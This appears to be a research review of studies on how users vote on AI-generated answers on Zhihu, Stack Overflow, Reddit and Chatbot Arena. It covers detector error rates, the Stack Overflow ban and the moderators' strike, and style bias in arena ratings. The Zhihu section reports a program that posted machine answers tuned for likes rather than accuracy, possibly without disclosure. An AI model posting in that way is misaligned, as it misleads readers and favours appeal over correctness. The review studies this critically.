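Votes on live sites are better evidence of what crowds reward than ratings in an experiment, provided researchers can tell which answers a model wrote. People who post answers seldom admit to using a model, so researchers have to either post generated answers themselves or run a detector (software that estimates whether a text was machine-generated) on other people's answers.

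### Ninety-six answers on Zhihu

For *An Adaptive Framework for Generating Systematic Explanatory Answer in Online Q&A Platforms*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) opened a new account on the Chinese site Zhihu and let a program run it during April and May 2024. Each day the program picked trending questions, wrote answers and posted them without human help. Its 96 answers averaged 5.73 upvotes, which was higher than the average for 79.8% of the people who answer questions on the site.

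One answer raised the average a lot by getting more than 250 of the roughly 550 upvotes. The other 95 averaged about three. Still, only 25% of the program's answers got no upvotes, compared with 58% of human answers. Human answers were 1.25 percentage points more likely to get between 10 and 100 upvotes and 0.16 points more likely to get over 100. But only five of the program's answers got more than ten upvotes, so chance could easily explain these differences.

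The comparison with people isn't fair. The program answered trending questions, which attract many readers, while the human figures come from 4.8 million users answering all kinds of questions, including some that hardly anyone reads. That difference alone could explain why so few of the program's answers went without an upvote. But the account started with no followers, which should have reduced its votes. Comparing its answers with human answers to the same 96 questions would have removed much of the doubt.

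Chen and colleagues also built the program to win votes. It planned its answers using outlines that a language model had drawn up by comparing the best and worst 5% of old Zhihu answers of each type. The score used to rank those answers was based 60% on likes, 30% on closeness in meaning to the question and 10% on length, and did not include accuracy. The trial therefore suggests that a machine can learn what Zhihu readers like, but it doesn't show how readers treat an answer pasted from a chatbot.

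The program searched the web before writing, which may have helped it get facts right, but the researchers didn't report checking the posted answers. They also didn't report whether the account told readers that a machine was writing. If it did, some of the votes may reflect what people think of machines.

### Stack Overflow in ChatGPT's first five days

Unlike the Zhihu researchers, who knew which answers were generated, Shan, Pienta and Thatcher (2024) had to rely on a detector in *Investigating the Relative Impact of Generative AI vs. Humans*. They collected 60,668 Stack Overflow answers posted between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 4 December, the day before the site's ban. The detector, which OpenAI had built to recognise the output of its older model GPT-2, flagged 16,715 of them as generated.

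They then compared the flagged answers with the other answers to the same questions, 40,023 answers in all. Their statistical model adjusted for fixed differences between authors and between questions, so a popular question or a well-known author could not by itself create a gap. Flagged answers got 0.02 fewer upvotes each, or one fewer for every 50 answers, against an average of 0.23. The gap was wider for authors with a higher reputation.

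Shan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have reduced its upvotes, but there is reason to doubt that the flagged answers were mostly ChatGPT's. According to the paper, the detector needs at least 250 characters, or roughly 40 to 50 words. Answers in the sample averaged only 27.6 words, so most were probably too short for it. Flagged answers were also about seven words shorter than the others, whereas ChatGPT's answers in Kabir's study were longer than the accepted human ones.

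The counts are also odd, because the flagged answers belonged to 3,791 questions. The final sample therefore has more than ten answers per question, while even the fairly popular questions in Amendola's study had about two. Perhaps the researchers' software counted comments or parts of answers as separate answers.

The study counted only upvotes, so an answer with five downvotes and no upvotes looks the same as one with no votes at all. If readers voted down wrong answers, the results would not show it.

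### What a detector's flag is worth

Shan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 99.3% for their detector and acknowledge that it may have made some mistakes. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it on a newer mixture of human writing and text from 12 models, and it was right 61.5% of the time.

Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow, tried detectors on its own data. *GPT on the platform*, a post by staff member Philippe, reports a test on 500 answers written before ChatGPT's release. A detector hosted by Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, wrongly flagged 18% of these human-written answers at its middle setting (its false positive rate). The post also estimates that about 2.5% of new answers on Stack Overflow in early 2023 were generated.

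Suppose a site has 10,000 answers, 2.5% of them generated, and a detector catches 90% of generated text, which is a generous assumption for an old detector. It flags 225 of the 250 generated answers, but it also wrongly flags 18% of the 9,750 human answers, which is 1,755. Only about 11% of the 1,980 flagged answers are generated.

Shan's detector flagged a larger share, 27.6% of all answers. The share actually generated may have been higher than 2.5%, since that estimate comes from after the ban and people were eager to try ChatGPT in its first days. The true share is the flagged share minus the false positive rate, all divided by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This gives (27.6 − 18) ÷ (90 − 18), or about 13.3%, in which case 43% of the flagged answers would be generated.

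| Per 10,000 answers | If 2.5% are generated | If 13.3% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers correctly flagged | 225 | 1,194 |
| Human answers wrongly flagged | 1,755 | 1,561 |
| Share of flagged answers that are generated | 11% | 43% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are generated | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Gap the study would find if the true gap were 0.10 upvotes | 0.011 | 0.042 |

The flagged group mixes generated and human answers, so its score mostly reflects the human ones. The last row shows how much this shrinks any true gap in votes between the two kinds of answer. In the first column, the flagged and unflagged groups differ by only 11 percentage points in their share of generated answers, so a comparison of their votes shows only 11% of the true gap. In the second column, it shows about 41%.

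The observed gap of 0.02 upvotes would correspond to a true gap of about 0.18 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Since the average is 0.23 upvotes, readers would hardly ever have upvoted generated answers in the first case, and generated answers would have received about a fifth fewer upvotes in the second.

Neither figure is a finding, because the calculation assumes that wrongly flagged human answers get as many votes as other human answers. They may get fewer, since flagged answers were shorter and Burghardt and colleagues found that voters favour answers that are long compared with their rivals. If readers treated generated answers exactly like unflagged human ones but gave wrongly flagged human answers 0.02 to 0.04 fewer upvotes, the wrongly flagged answers alone would produce the reported gap of 0.02.

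Stack Exchange (2023) cited research in which detectors flagged 45 to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers as machine-generated. If voters mark down awkward English, as the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment did, these false flags will also make generated answers look less popular than they are.

The 18% false positive rate is also uncertain. Philippe's test used answers of at least 400 characters, much longer than most of Shan's, and may have used a different detector. With the test's margin of error alone, 3.4 percentage points either way, the generated share of Shan's flagged answers could be anywhere from 29 to 56%. If the false positive rate on short answers were 27.6%, the detector would have flagged just as many answers even if none had been generated.

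Even with a stricter cut-off score of 0.90, the Hugging Face detector flagged one human answer in 13. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) uses a cut-off of 90% to count generated answers, though not necessarily with the same detector. The staff wanted fewer than one in 50 human answers to be wrongly flagged before they would discuss using a detector. They reached that rate only at 0.9975, where they had too little data to be sure. If a detector wrongly flagged one human answer in 50 and caught 90% of generated answers, nearly half of its flags would still be wrong on a site where 2.5% of answers are generated.

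Combining detectors also involves a trade-off. An earlier staff survey found an overall false positive rate of 32%. Requiring two detectors to agree lowered the rate to about 12%, while acting when either one flagged an answer raised it to around 50%.

### How many posts are generated

Stack Exchange based its estimate of 2.5% on saved drafts, not on a detector. The site saves a draft a few seconds after an author stops typing, so someone who writes an answer on the page usually leaves many drafts, while someone who pastes in a finished one leaves few. Plenty of people write elsewhere and paste, so the number of drafts can't show whether a particular answer is generated. But if answers with few drafts suddenly become more common across the site, chatbots are a likely reason.

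By this method, the site received about 700 generated answers a week from January to March 2023, but only 70 to 100 a week later on. Philippe warns that the measure is noisy and sometimes gives negative numbers. It would also miss generated answers that people edited after pasting, which presumably became more common once the site had banned generated answers.

The falling estimate was hard to reconcile with the number of users moderators were suspending. About 7% of the people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Philippe calculated that if all of them had used ChatGPT, the site should have been receiving at least 330 generated answers a week. Either many suspensions were mistaken or the draft data failed to capture a lot of generated text. He favoured the first explanation but could not rule out the second.

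Other sites look very different. Sun and colleagues trained their own detector and ran it on 2.4 million posts from the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Reddit.

| Site | Flagged in January 2022 | Flagged in the last month studied | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% (October 2024) | 1.36% |
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
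| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

False positives matter a great deal for Reddit but hardly at all for Quora. If the detector catches 98% of generated text, which is close to its accuracy in tests, the formula used for Stack Overflow gives a true share of generated comments on Reddit of about 0.8%, and people wrote more than two thirds of the flagged comments.

These false positive rates are low partly because Sun and colleagues trained the detector on older posts from the same three sites. Detectors without that training can do much worse. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran several on Reddit comments from 2019, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write them. Binoculars, a well-regarded detector, flagged 15 to 21% of the comments, depending on the community, and RADAR flagged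 40 to 73%.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. They corrected for the detectors' false positives and false negatives, using pages from before 2022 to measure how often each detector flags human writing, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones. These figures don't measure how many answers on any question-and-answer site are generated, but they are a reason not to assume that Stack Overflow's 2.5% from early 2023 still holds there or on other sites.

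### Flagged comments on Reddit

A study of Reddit points the other way from the Stack Overflow result. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied nine million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how closely a text's wording fits what a language model would expect. To limit false positives, they flagged only comments that scored at least 0.99 and left out any shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

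The researchers compared the vote scores of flagged and unflagged comments within each community and month that had at least 50 of each, which gave 102 comparisons. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of unflagged comments and counted a difference only if more than half the samples showed a statistically significant one. Flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the 26 comparisons that passed this test. The exception was a world news community in June 2023.

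In the other 76 comparisons, which were the majority, the researchers found no consistent difference between the scores of flagged and human comments. The comparisons that favoured flagged comments came from only a few communities. Ten were from a relationship advice forum, where a flagged comment outscored a human one 28 percentage points more often than the reverse. Another seven came mainly from a forum for teenagers.

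The results for the teenagers' forum start in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. La Cava and colleagues looked at some of these early flagged comments, found that they were repetitive and had little punctuation, and attributed them to older text generators. But teenagers also repeat phrases and skip punctuation, and a detector that looks for predictable wording could flag a popular copied joke. At least some of the forum's apparent preference for generated text may therefore be a preference for human-written text.

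The relationship forum provides more convincing evidence, because its cases run from December 2022 to November 2024, when people were using chatbots. However, relationship questions rarely have a correct answer. La Cava and colleagues found that flagged comments in support communities expressed more warmth and appreciation than human ones, and readers with relationship troubles may reasonably value that.

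Later work raises doubts about the detector. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, had four models reply to real Reddit posts and checked whether Fast-DetectGPT could tell the replies from human comments. Given a random generated reply and a random human comment, it would score the generated one higher 79% of the time for GPT-4o, but only 55 to 66% of the time for the other three models. Guessing would give 50%. Their comments could be as short as 200 characters, and the detector should do better on the longer ones in La Cava's study. Even so, the comments it flagged there were probably the most obviously machine-like, and the votes on subtler ones are unknown.

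Ibrahim and Zaki avoided the problem by comparing average detector scores instead of labelling individual comments. They compared scores from before and after ChatGPT's release, in communities that give practical advice and in hobby communities, so any constant bias in the detector cancels out. They found no extra rise in generated comments in the advice communities. The method can estimate how common generated text is, but it can't show how people voted on it, because that requires knowing which comments were generated.

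### Deleted answers, early answers and popular authors

Even with a perfect detector, a researcher who downloads the surviving answers would get a selected sample, because moderators delete answers that they think are generated. Stack Exchange called the amount deleted by mid-2023 "truly astounding". On MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, the author also loses any reputation that a deleted answer earned, according to the policy quoted in *UQ* (2025).

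When moderators delete bad generated answers, the average score of the rest rises even if readers haven't changed their minds. In an invented example, 60 of 100 generated answers are good and average a score of 1, and 40 are bad and average −1, so the overall average is 0.2. If moderators delete half of the bad ones, the average rises to 0.5, and generated answers look more than twice as popular. If moderators had already deleted many of ChatGPT's answers when Shan and colleagues downloaded their data, humans would have written an even larger share of the flagged answers.

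Which generated answers stay on a site depends on which ones people recognise as generated. In *Moderator run AI detection accuracy experiment results*, the Stack Exchange users wizzwizz4 and Mithical (2024) describe building an imitation question-and-answer site and asking 33 volunteers to classify its posts as human or generated. Unlike a detector, the volunteers could see the question, the time of posting and the author's other posts. On average, they correctly classified 92% of human posts and 74% of generated ones. The figures are rough because the volunteers were self-selected and the models dated from late 2023. They suggest that moderators would have missed a sizeable minority of generated answers, presumably the ones that sounded most human.

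Software has since helped moderators find more generated answers. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SOGPTSpotter*, built a detector for Stack Overflow that compares each answer with one that ChatGPT writes to the same question. Moderators took down 47 posts that it flagged. The detector would be a poor tool for studying votes, though, because its examples of human writing were all accepted answers with more than five upvotes, written by users with over 1,000 reputation points. A detector trained on them could learn to treat the style of popular answers as a sign of human writing.

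Timing can also distort the comparison. A chatbot writes an answer in seconds, so whoever pastes it can be the first to reply. The studies of human answers found that early votes and a high place on the page bring in more votes later. Shan's adjustment for the question doesn't remove this advantage, because it differs between answers to the same question. On Reddit, a comment directly under a popular post usually has more readers than one deep in a thread, and La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they matched comments only by community and month. The flagged comments were also longer than the human ones in every type of community, and longer answers tend to attract more votes whoever writes them.

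Authors' popularity also affects the result, because people with small audiences get fewer likes whatever they write. Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles on Medium got fewer likes and comments than unflagged ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that readers dislike generated text. Flagged articles were most common among authors with no more than 1,000 followers. An average of 54% of these authors' articles were flagged, compared with 25% or less for the most followed authors.

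Shan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each author's flagged answers with the same author's other answers. People who posted only one answer in those five days therefore don't contribute to the estimate of the gap, and they may include many who joined in just to try out ChatGPT. On Reddit, about 2% of active users wrote all the flagged comments, so the results there may partly reflect how popular a few heavy users were.

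### Votes and accuracy on the same answers

None of these studies checked whether the answers were correct, so their results can't show whether voters noticed ChatGPT's errors on Stack Overflow or overlooked errors in generated answers on Zhihu and Reddit. Generated answers that received high votes may have been good answers. No published study appears to have graded generated answers from a live site for accuracy and compared the grades with the votes.

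*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It compared Stack Overflow answers with model-generated ones. After ChatGPT's release, answers from people who mainly use the site to find information became more similar in meaning to the model's. Askers accepted a smaller share of these people's answers, while the accepted share rose for regular contributors. The study gives inaccuracy as one possible reason for the decline, but also suggests that askers may increasingly prefer established contributors. The answers were not graded for accuracy, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

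In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rated 200 replies to 50 requests for advice on Reddit. Some were popular human comments, and others were generated for the study and never posted, so they received no votes. The experts preferred the generated replies. They also rated the top-voted human comments above those at the 90th percentile, which is some evidence that votes on human advice agree with expert opinion. But the experts rated perceived quality, and they mistook about one in five human comments for machine-generated ones.

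*UQ* includes accuracy checks but, again, no data on votes. Its researchers have models attempt unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, and people verify an answer before the researchers consider posting it. Even if they posted many of these answers, votes on them would reveal little about how readers treat wrong answers, because the checks are meant to keep wrong answers off the site.

The most promising material may be a list that wizzwizz4 and Mithical used while preparing their experiment. It contains roughly a hundred Stack Overflow posts whose authors admitted using AI after a moderator contacted them, so no detector is needed to identify them. Programmers could test the code and compare the results with the votes each answer received before it was deleted. But the list contains only answers that moderators noticed, and many may have been deleted before they collected more than a vote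 or two.

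## Bans on generated answers as natural experiments

Bans let researchers study generated answers without identifying which posts were generated. If some sites ban generated answers and others allow them, researchers can compare the two groups of sites before and after the ban.

### The ban on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's moderators announced a ban on ChatGPT answers on the site's discussion board on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. They said that too few of the answers were correct, though they "typically look like they might be good", and that many people were posting them without the expertise or willingness to check them (Vice, *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*). They also complained that recognising a bad answer took expertise and that checking answers had swamped the site's volunteers (Spiria, *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack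 Overflow*).

In effect, the moderators had decided that ordinary voting and reviewing were no longer enough to deal with generated answers. They gave no error rate, and Kabir and colleagues didn't publish their figure of 52% until the following year.

The ban applies to generated answers whether or not they are correct. Its announcement threatened sanctions against people believed to have used ChatGPT "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Moderators who enforce it therefore delete some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

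They called the ban temporary, but it was still in place when DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the company was testing generated answers on three of its smaller sites. Those answers stay hidden until an established user approves them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, from September 2026, also describes the ban as a site rule.

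The help page that DevClass describes gives different reasons for the ban. Readers expect answers written by people, generated answers can't reliably cite sources, and anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere. That last reason would still apply if every generated answer were correct.

### Comparing two changes

Eighteen of the nearly 180 Stack Exchange sites had banned generated answers by April 2023, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*. Simply comparing one of these sites before and after its ban would be misleading, because much else changed in those months, most importantly the arrival of ChatGPT.

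Researchers use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on a site without a ban from the change on a site with one. In an invented example, average upvotes per answer rise from 2.0 to 2.3 on the site with the ban and fall from 3.0 to 2.8 on the other site. The changes are +0.3 and −0.2, so the estimated effect of the ban is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5 upvotes per answer.

The method assumes that the two sites would have changed by the same amount if neither had a ban. Researchers usually check whether the sites followed parallel trends before the ban. That check is weaker than usual for Stack Overflow, because nearly all the data from before its ban also predate ChatGPT. Even if two sites followed parallel trends throughout 2022, ChatGPT could still have affected them differently.

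### More upvotes after the ban

*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on the forum, and they received more upvotes. The study takes the upvotes as a sign that the community thought the answers were better. Stack Overflow also had fewer new questions, answers and first-time contributors.

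The paper's online appendix reports a gain of 0.81 upvotes per answer in one check and 0.40 in another, whether or not the calculation allows for answers that contain code. These are large gains for a site where, by Shan and colleagues' count, answers averaged 0.23 upvotes in the days before the ban, although that count has its own problems.

In the check that showed 0.81 more upvotes, answers also grew longer by 0.37, apparently measured in words. A change that small can be statistically significant in a sample of 877,220 answers. But it is too small to affect votes, so if the units are right, extra length does not explain the extra upvotes. Changes in tone, complexity or layout could still have contributed.

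Several other explanations don't require the answers to be any more accurate. People were posting fewer answers, so each one may have had less competition for votes. If readers cast 100 upvotes, the average is 2 across 50 answers but 2.5 across 40. The ban could also have made readers more generous by assuring them that people had written the answers. In the medical experiments, people found replies more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them.

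The remaining questions may also have been harder, and harder questions may need longer answers with or without a ban. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that questions and answers on the site grew longer and questions became more difficult after ChatGPT's release, and suggests that people were taking their easy questions to the chatbot. *Unraveling the Impact* found no discernible change in questions compared with the Reddit forum, but its appendix checks question length with only 2,068 observations. The margin of error runs from about 58 words shorter to 116 words longer, so the check could easily have missed a substantial change.

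A difference-in-differences estimate can also be positive when nothing has improved on the site with the ban. In the invented example, the estimate would still be 0.5 if answers on that site had stayed at 2.0 upvotes and those on the other site had fallen from 3.0 to 2.5. Something similar could have happened on Reddit, where people could still post generated answers and readers may have disliked them. The researchers recognised that changes on Reddit could be producing their results for writing style, and ran the experiment with 440 people partly to rule this out.

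Participants in that experiment imagined answering a question on a forum that had banned generative AI, but did not write an answer. They rated how the ban would change what they did, on a scale from −2 ("extremely decrease") to 2 ("extremely increase"). On average, they expected to put in more effort (0.62), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly more depth of knowledge (0.11). The researchers used these ratings as stand-ins for length, positive tone and complexity.

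They interpret the results as signalling: people who feel that AI threatens their standing as experts work harder to show what they know. In written comments, 83 of the 440 participants stressed that their expertise did not depend on a tool. But people who can't use a model have to put in more effort even if they don't want to impress anyone. Ratings for depth of knowledge, the measure closest to correctness, hardly changed.

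The study used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a second natural experiment and reports that the results support its main findings. ChatGPT was already available in Italy before the ban, so this comparison avoids the timing problem on Stack Overflow. Together, the two bans provide better evidence that people write differently when they can't use a chatbot than the Stack Overflow comparison does alone. Neither votes nor measures of wording can show whether the answers people write without a chatbot are more often correct.

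### Fewer and worse posts, or more questions

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, found that bans on Stack Exchange sites reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers, and that fewer questions were resolved. They compared sites with and without bans using generalized synthetic control, a method related to difference-in-differences. It uses the sites without bans to predict how each site with a ban would have developed without one, then compares the prediction with what happened.

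Their explanation is that people partly replaced the banned answers with even worse ones of their own. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are generated and average 4 points for quality, while the other 90 average 5. The average is 4.9, and deleting the generated answers would raise it to 5. If 10 new human answers replace them and the average falls to 4.8, the new ones must average only 3.

This reasoning holds only if the other 90 answers stay as good as they were. Regular contributors might have put in less work after the ban, or the questions might have become harder to answer. Wang and Zheng argue that worse answers discouraged people from asking good questions, so more than one thing was changing at once.

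Stack Exchange's records contain no grades for accuracy, so any measure of quality based only on them reflects what readers liked or how answers were written.

*The Double-edged Effect* studied the same wave of bans and found that they led to more questions. It matched 15 sites with bans to 85 similar sites without them, using data from ChatGPT's release to early April 2023. Its results differ from those of both earlier studies.

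| Study | Comparison | Questions | Answers | Sign of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unraveling the Impact* | Stack Overflow and a Reddit forum | Fewer | Fewer, but longer | More upvotes per answer |
| Wang and Zheng | Stack Exchange sites with and without bans | Fewer and worse | Fewer and worse | Fewer resolved questions |
| *The Double-edged Effect* | 15 matched sites with bans and 85 without | 13% more | Same number per question | Fewer questions with a quickly accepted answer |

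Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of sites. *The Double-edged Effect* describes Wang and Zheng's sample as dominated by Stack Overflow. Its own sample can't include Stack Overflow, because even the busiest site in it never had more than about 525 questions in a week. The study found no clear effects on science and technology sites. On other sites, such as those about culture and everyday life, the number of questions rose by about a quarter, while the share with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 6.7 percentage points.

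The overall figures are also less reliable than those for non-technical sites. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a method designed for policies that start on different dates, they found no clear effect across all the sites together, but they again found more questions and fewer quick acceptances on the non-technical ones.

To assess accuracy, the researchers gave ChatGPT 1,612 older questions from across the network, and two graduates compared its answers with the accepted ones. They rated its reliability 3.4 out of 5 on average. After a ban, quick acceptances fell by 5.1 percentage points on the sites where ChatGPT was more reliable and hardly changed on the others. This is what one would expect if some of the banned answers had been solving askers' problems and the askers could tell.

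But the loss of generated answers is probably too small to explain the whole drop. A detector flagged 3.6% of the answers in the study, and non-technical sites had roughly 1.3 answers per question, or about five flagged answers per 100 questions. Even if askers had quickly accepted all five, their loss would not account for all of the 6.7 acceptances that disappeared per 100 questions. The 6.7 estimate has a wide margin of error (from about 2 to 12), however, and the detector may have missed many generated answers. Another reason the researchers offer is that people on these sites began to ask longer and more subjective questions after the ban, which would take longer to answer well.

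The bans seem to have reduced the number of generated answers. The share that the detector flagged was similar on both groups of sites before the bans, then fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. A constant rate of false alarms would cancel out in this comparison.

### Votes after ChatGPT's release

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) found in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* that the average numbers of upvotes and downvotes on Stack Overflow posts did not change significantly after ChatGPT's release. They counted only the votes each post received in its first five weeks, so that older posts would have no head start. They took votes as a rough measure of quality and concluded that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as poor ones.

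This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.4 to 0.8 upvotes per answer, since the ban began in the same week as the "after" period. If votes on Stack Overflow were flat, much of the gain in *Unraveling the Impact* must have come from falling votes on Reddit. The two results are not strictly comparable, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged questions and answers together, so a rise for answers could have cancelled out a fall for questions.

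The studies also attribute the same decline in activity to different causes. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT reduced posting by 16% on average. They compared Stack Overflow with two sites about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at, and with programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. *Unraveling the Impact* attributes a fall in posting to the ban, because users of its comparison forum had access to ChatGPT but faced no ban. Both could be partly right, but neither comparison can separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the ban.

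Stable votes are weak evidence of stable accuracy. The number of votes on a post depends on how many people read it, so if posts and readers decline together, votes per post can stay the same while quality changes. Voters who missed errors before ChatGPT could also have kept missing them afterwards, even if errors became more common.

Results differ when measured by acceptance instead of upvotes. *Navigating the Changing Landscape* used acceptance because its data contained only running vote totals, which don't show when votes arrived. When ChatGPT was released, the share of answers accepted fell by about two percentage points for people who had mainly asked questions and rose by about as much for people who had mainly answered them. Opposite changes like these can leave the overall average almost unchanged.

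Some of the people who had mainly asked questions were probably using ChatGPT despite the ban, since their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. The researchers found that neither harder questions nor more competing answers seemed to explain the drop in acceptance for this group. But of those in the group who answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT's release, 2,802 answered any in the year after it and 4,506 did not, so the drop may partly reflect which people kept answering.

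### Suspensions and the moderators' strike

Moderators enforced the ban by deleting answers and suspending the people who posted them. At the end of May 2023, the company said its internal evidence strongly suggested that excessive suspensions were driving away many legitimate contributors. It told moderators to stop using detector results, or their own impression that writing looked machine-made, as grounds for suspension.

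*Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a post on the discussion board of another site in the network, took this to mean that generated answers were now allowed if they met the usual standards. Moderators objected to both the decision and the way the company had made it. The version of the policy it had sent them privately differed from the one it published a day later. Their open letter, *Moderation Strike*, complained that generated content was now "de facto allowed", and in early June many of them stopped work.

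Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the strike in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, using 2,070 messages from the network's discussion board and 14 interviews with users, moderators and former staff. Moderators felt the company was blaming them for trusting detectors, when they had relied mainly on heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting generated or poor answers). If they did rely mainly on heuristics, the high false positive rates the company found for detectors are weak evidence of how many suspensions were mistaken.

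But the moderators' reply doesn't show that their judgement was accurate. The company said it could not confirm that judgements based on writing style worked, and the volunteers in wizzwizz4 and Mithical's experiment misclassified about 8% of human posts. Moderators may do better because they have more experience and can look at a person's whole history. Philippe's comparison of suspensions with the estimated number of generated answers did not establish how many suspensions were mistaken.

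Mistaken suspensions would also affect how we should interpret the ban studies. *Unraveling the Impact* found fewer answers and fewer first-time contributors after the ban. Some people may have stopped contributing because they could no longer use ChatGPT, while others may have written their own answers and left after being falsely accused. A site considering a ban could prevent the second kind of loss through better enforcement, but the first comes from the rule itself.

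The strike was about more than AI. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the same problem would probably not have caused a strike in 2015, before the company lost the community's trust by removing a well-known moderator without warning in 2019. Contributors were also angry that the company had stopped publishing copies of the site's data, which most of these studies use. The strike ended in August with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in running the network.

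Those two months might have served as another natural experiment, because the ban was enforced much less on every site at once. But many ordinary users joined the strike and stopped asking, answering and voting. If votes changed that summer, the cause could be either the answers that moderators left up or the absence of those voters.

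## Blind votes between chatbots and the correction for style

Models write every answer on Chatbot Arena, so researchers don't need a detector to identify machine-generated text. Voters don't know which model wrote which answer, and there are enough votes to estimate how much length and formatting influence voters. The site publishes rankings that adjust for both.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a group called LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. LMArena said it raised $100 million in seed funding. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns money by selling evaluations to model makers and other businesses. It therefore has a commercial interest in people trusting its rankings, and its rivals have an interest in finding fault with them.

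### From votes to ratings

Visitors can vote blind or compare two named models of their choice, but only the blind votes count towards the public ranking.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, *a* and *b*:

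chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The number e is about 2.718. Equal ratings give a chance of 50%, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. It follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

The method can compare models that were never paired in a vote. Suppose model A beats B in 60% of their votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C equally often. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time.

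Arena shows its ratings on the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In September 2026, it listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a far cheaper model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1475. That 31-point gap gives Claude Fable 5 about a 54% chance of winning a vote between the two. When leading models are this close, a modest preference for one style of writing can change their order.

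The ratings only compare models with each other. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating can't show what share of a model's answers are right. Voters' expectations can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards for chatbots have been rising.

Giving each model a single rating is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. The paper attributes this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order, but it matters to a company that wants to know how much better its new version is than the old one.

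### Adding style to the equation

In August 2024, *LMSYS's Does style matter?* added four features of the answers to the formula: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that A wins became

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

where *s* is the style advantage of A's answer over B's.

To calculate *s*, LMSYS first takes the difference between the two answers' values on each feature and divides it by the sum of the two values. For length, 40 tokens against 20 gives 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these figures so that it can compare the features, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results.

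The regression estimates the ratings and the style coefficients together from the votes. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length. If a model beats the same opponents more often when its answers are unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
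| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of the regression, because long answers tend to contain more lists, headers and bold text.

Suppose two equally strong models answer the same question in 400 and 200 tokens. The difference in length divided by the total length is one third. Assume, for illustration, that this equals one unit after normalisation. The longer answer then has a style advantage of 0.249 and a 56% chance of winning. If it is also one unit ahead on each of lists, headers and bold, the advantage is 0.323 and the chance is 58%.

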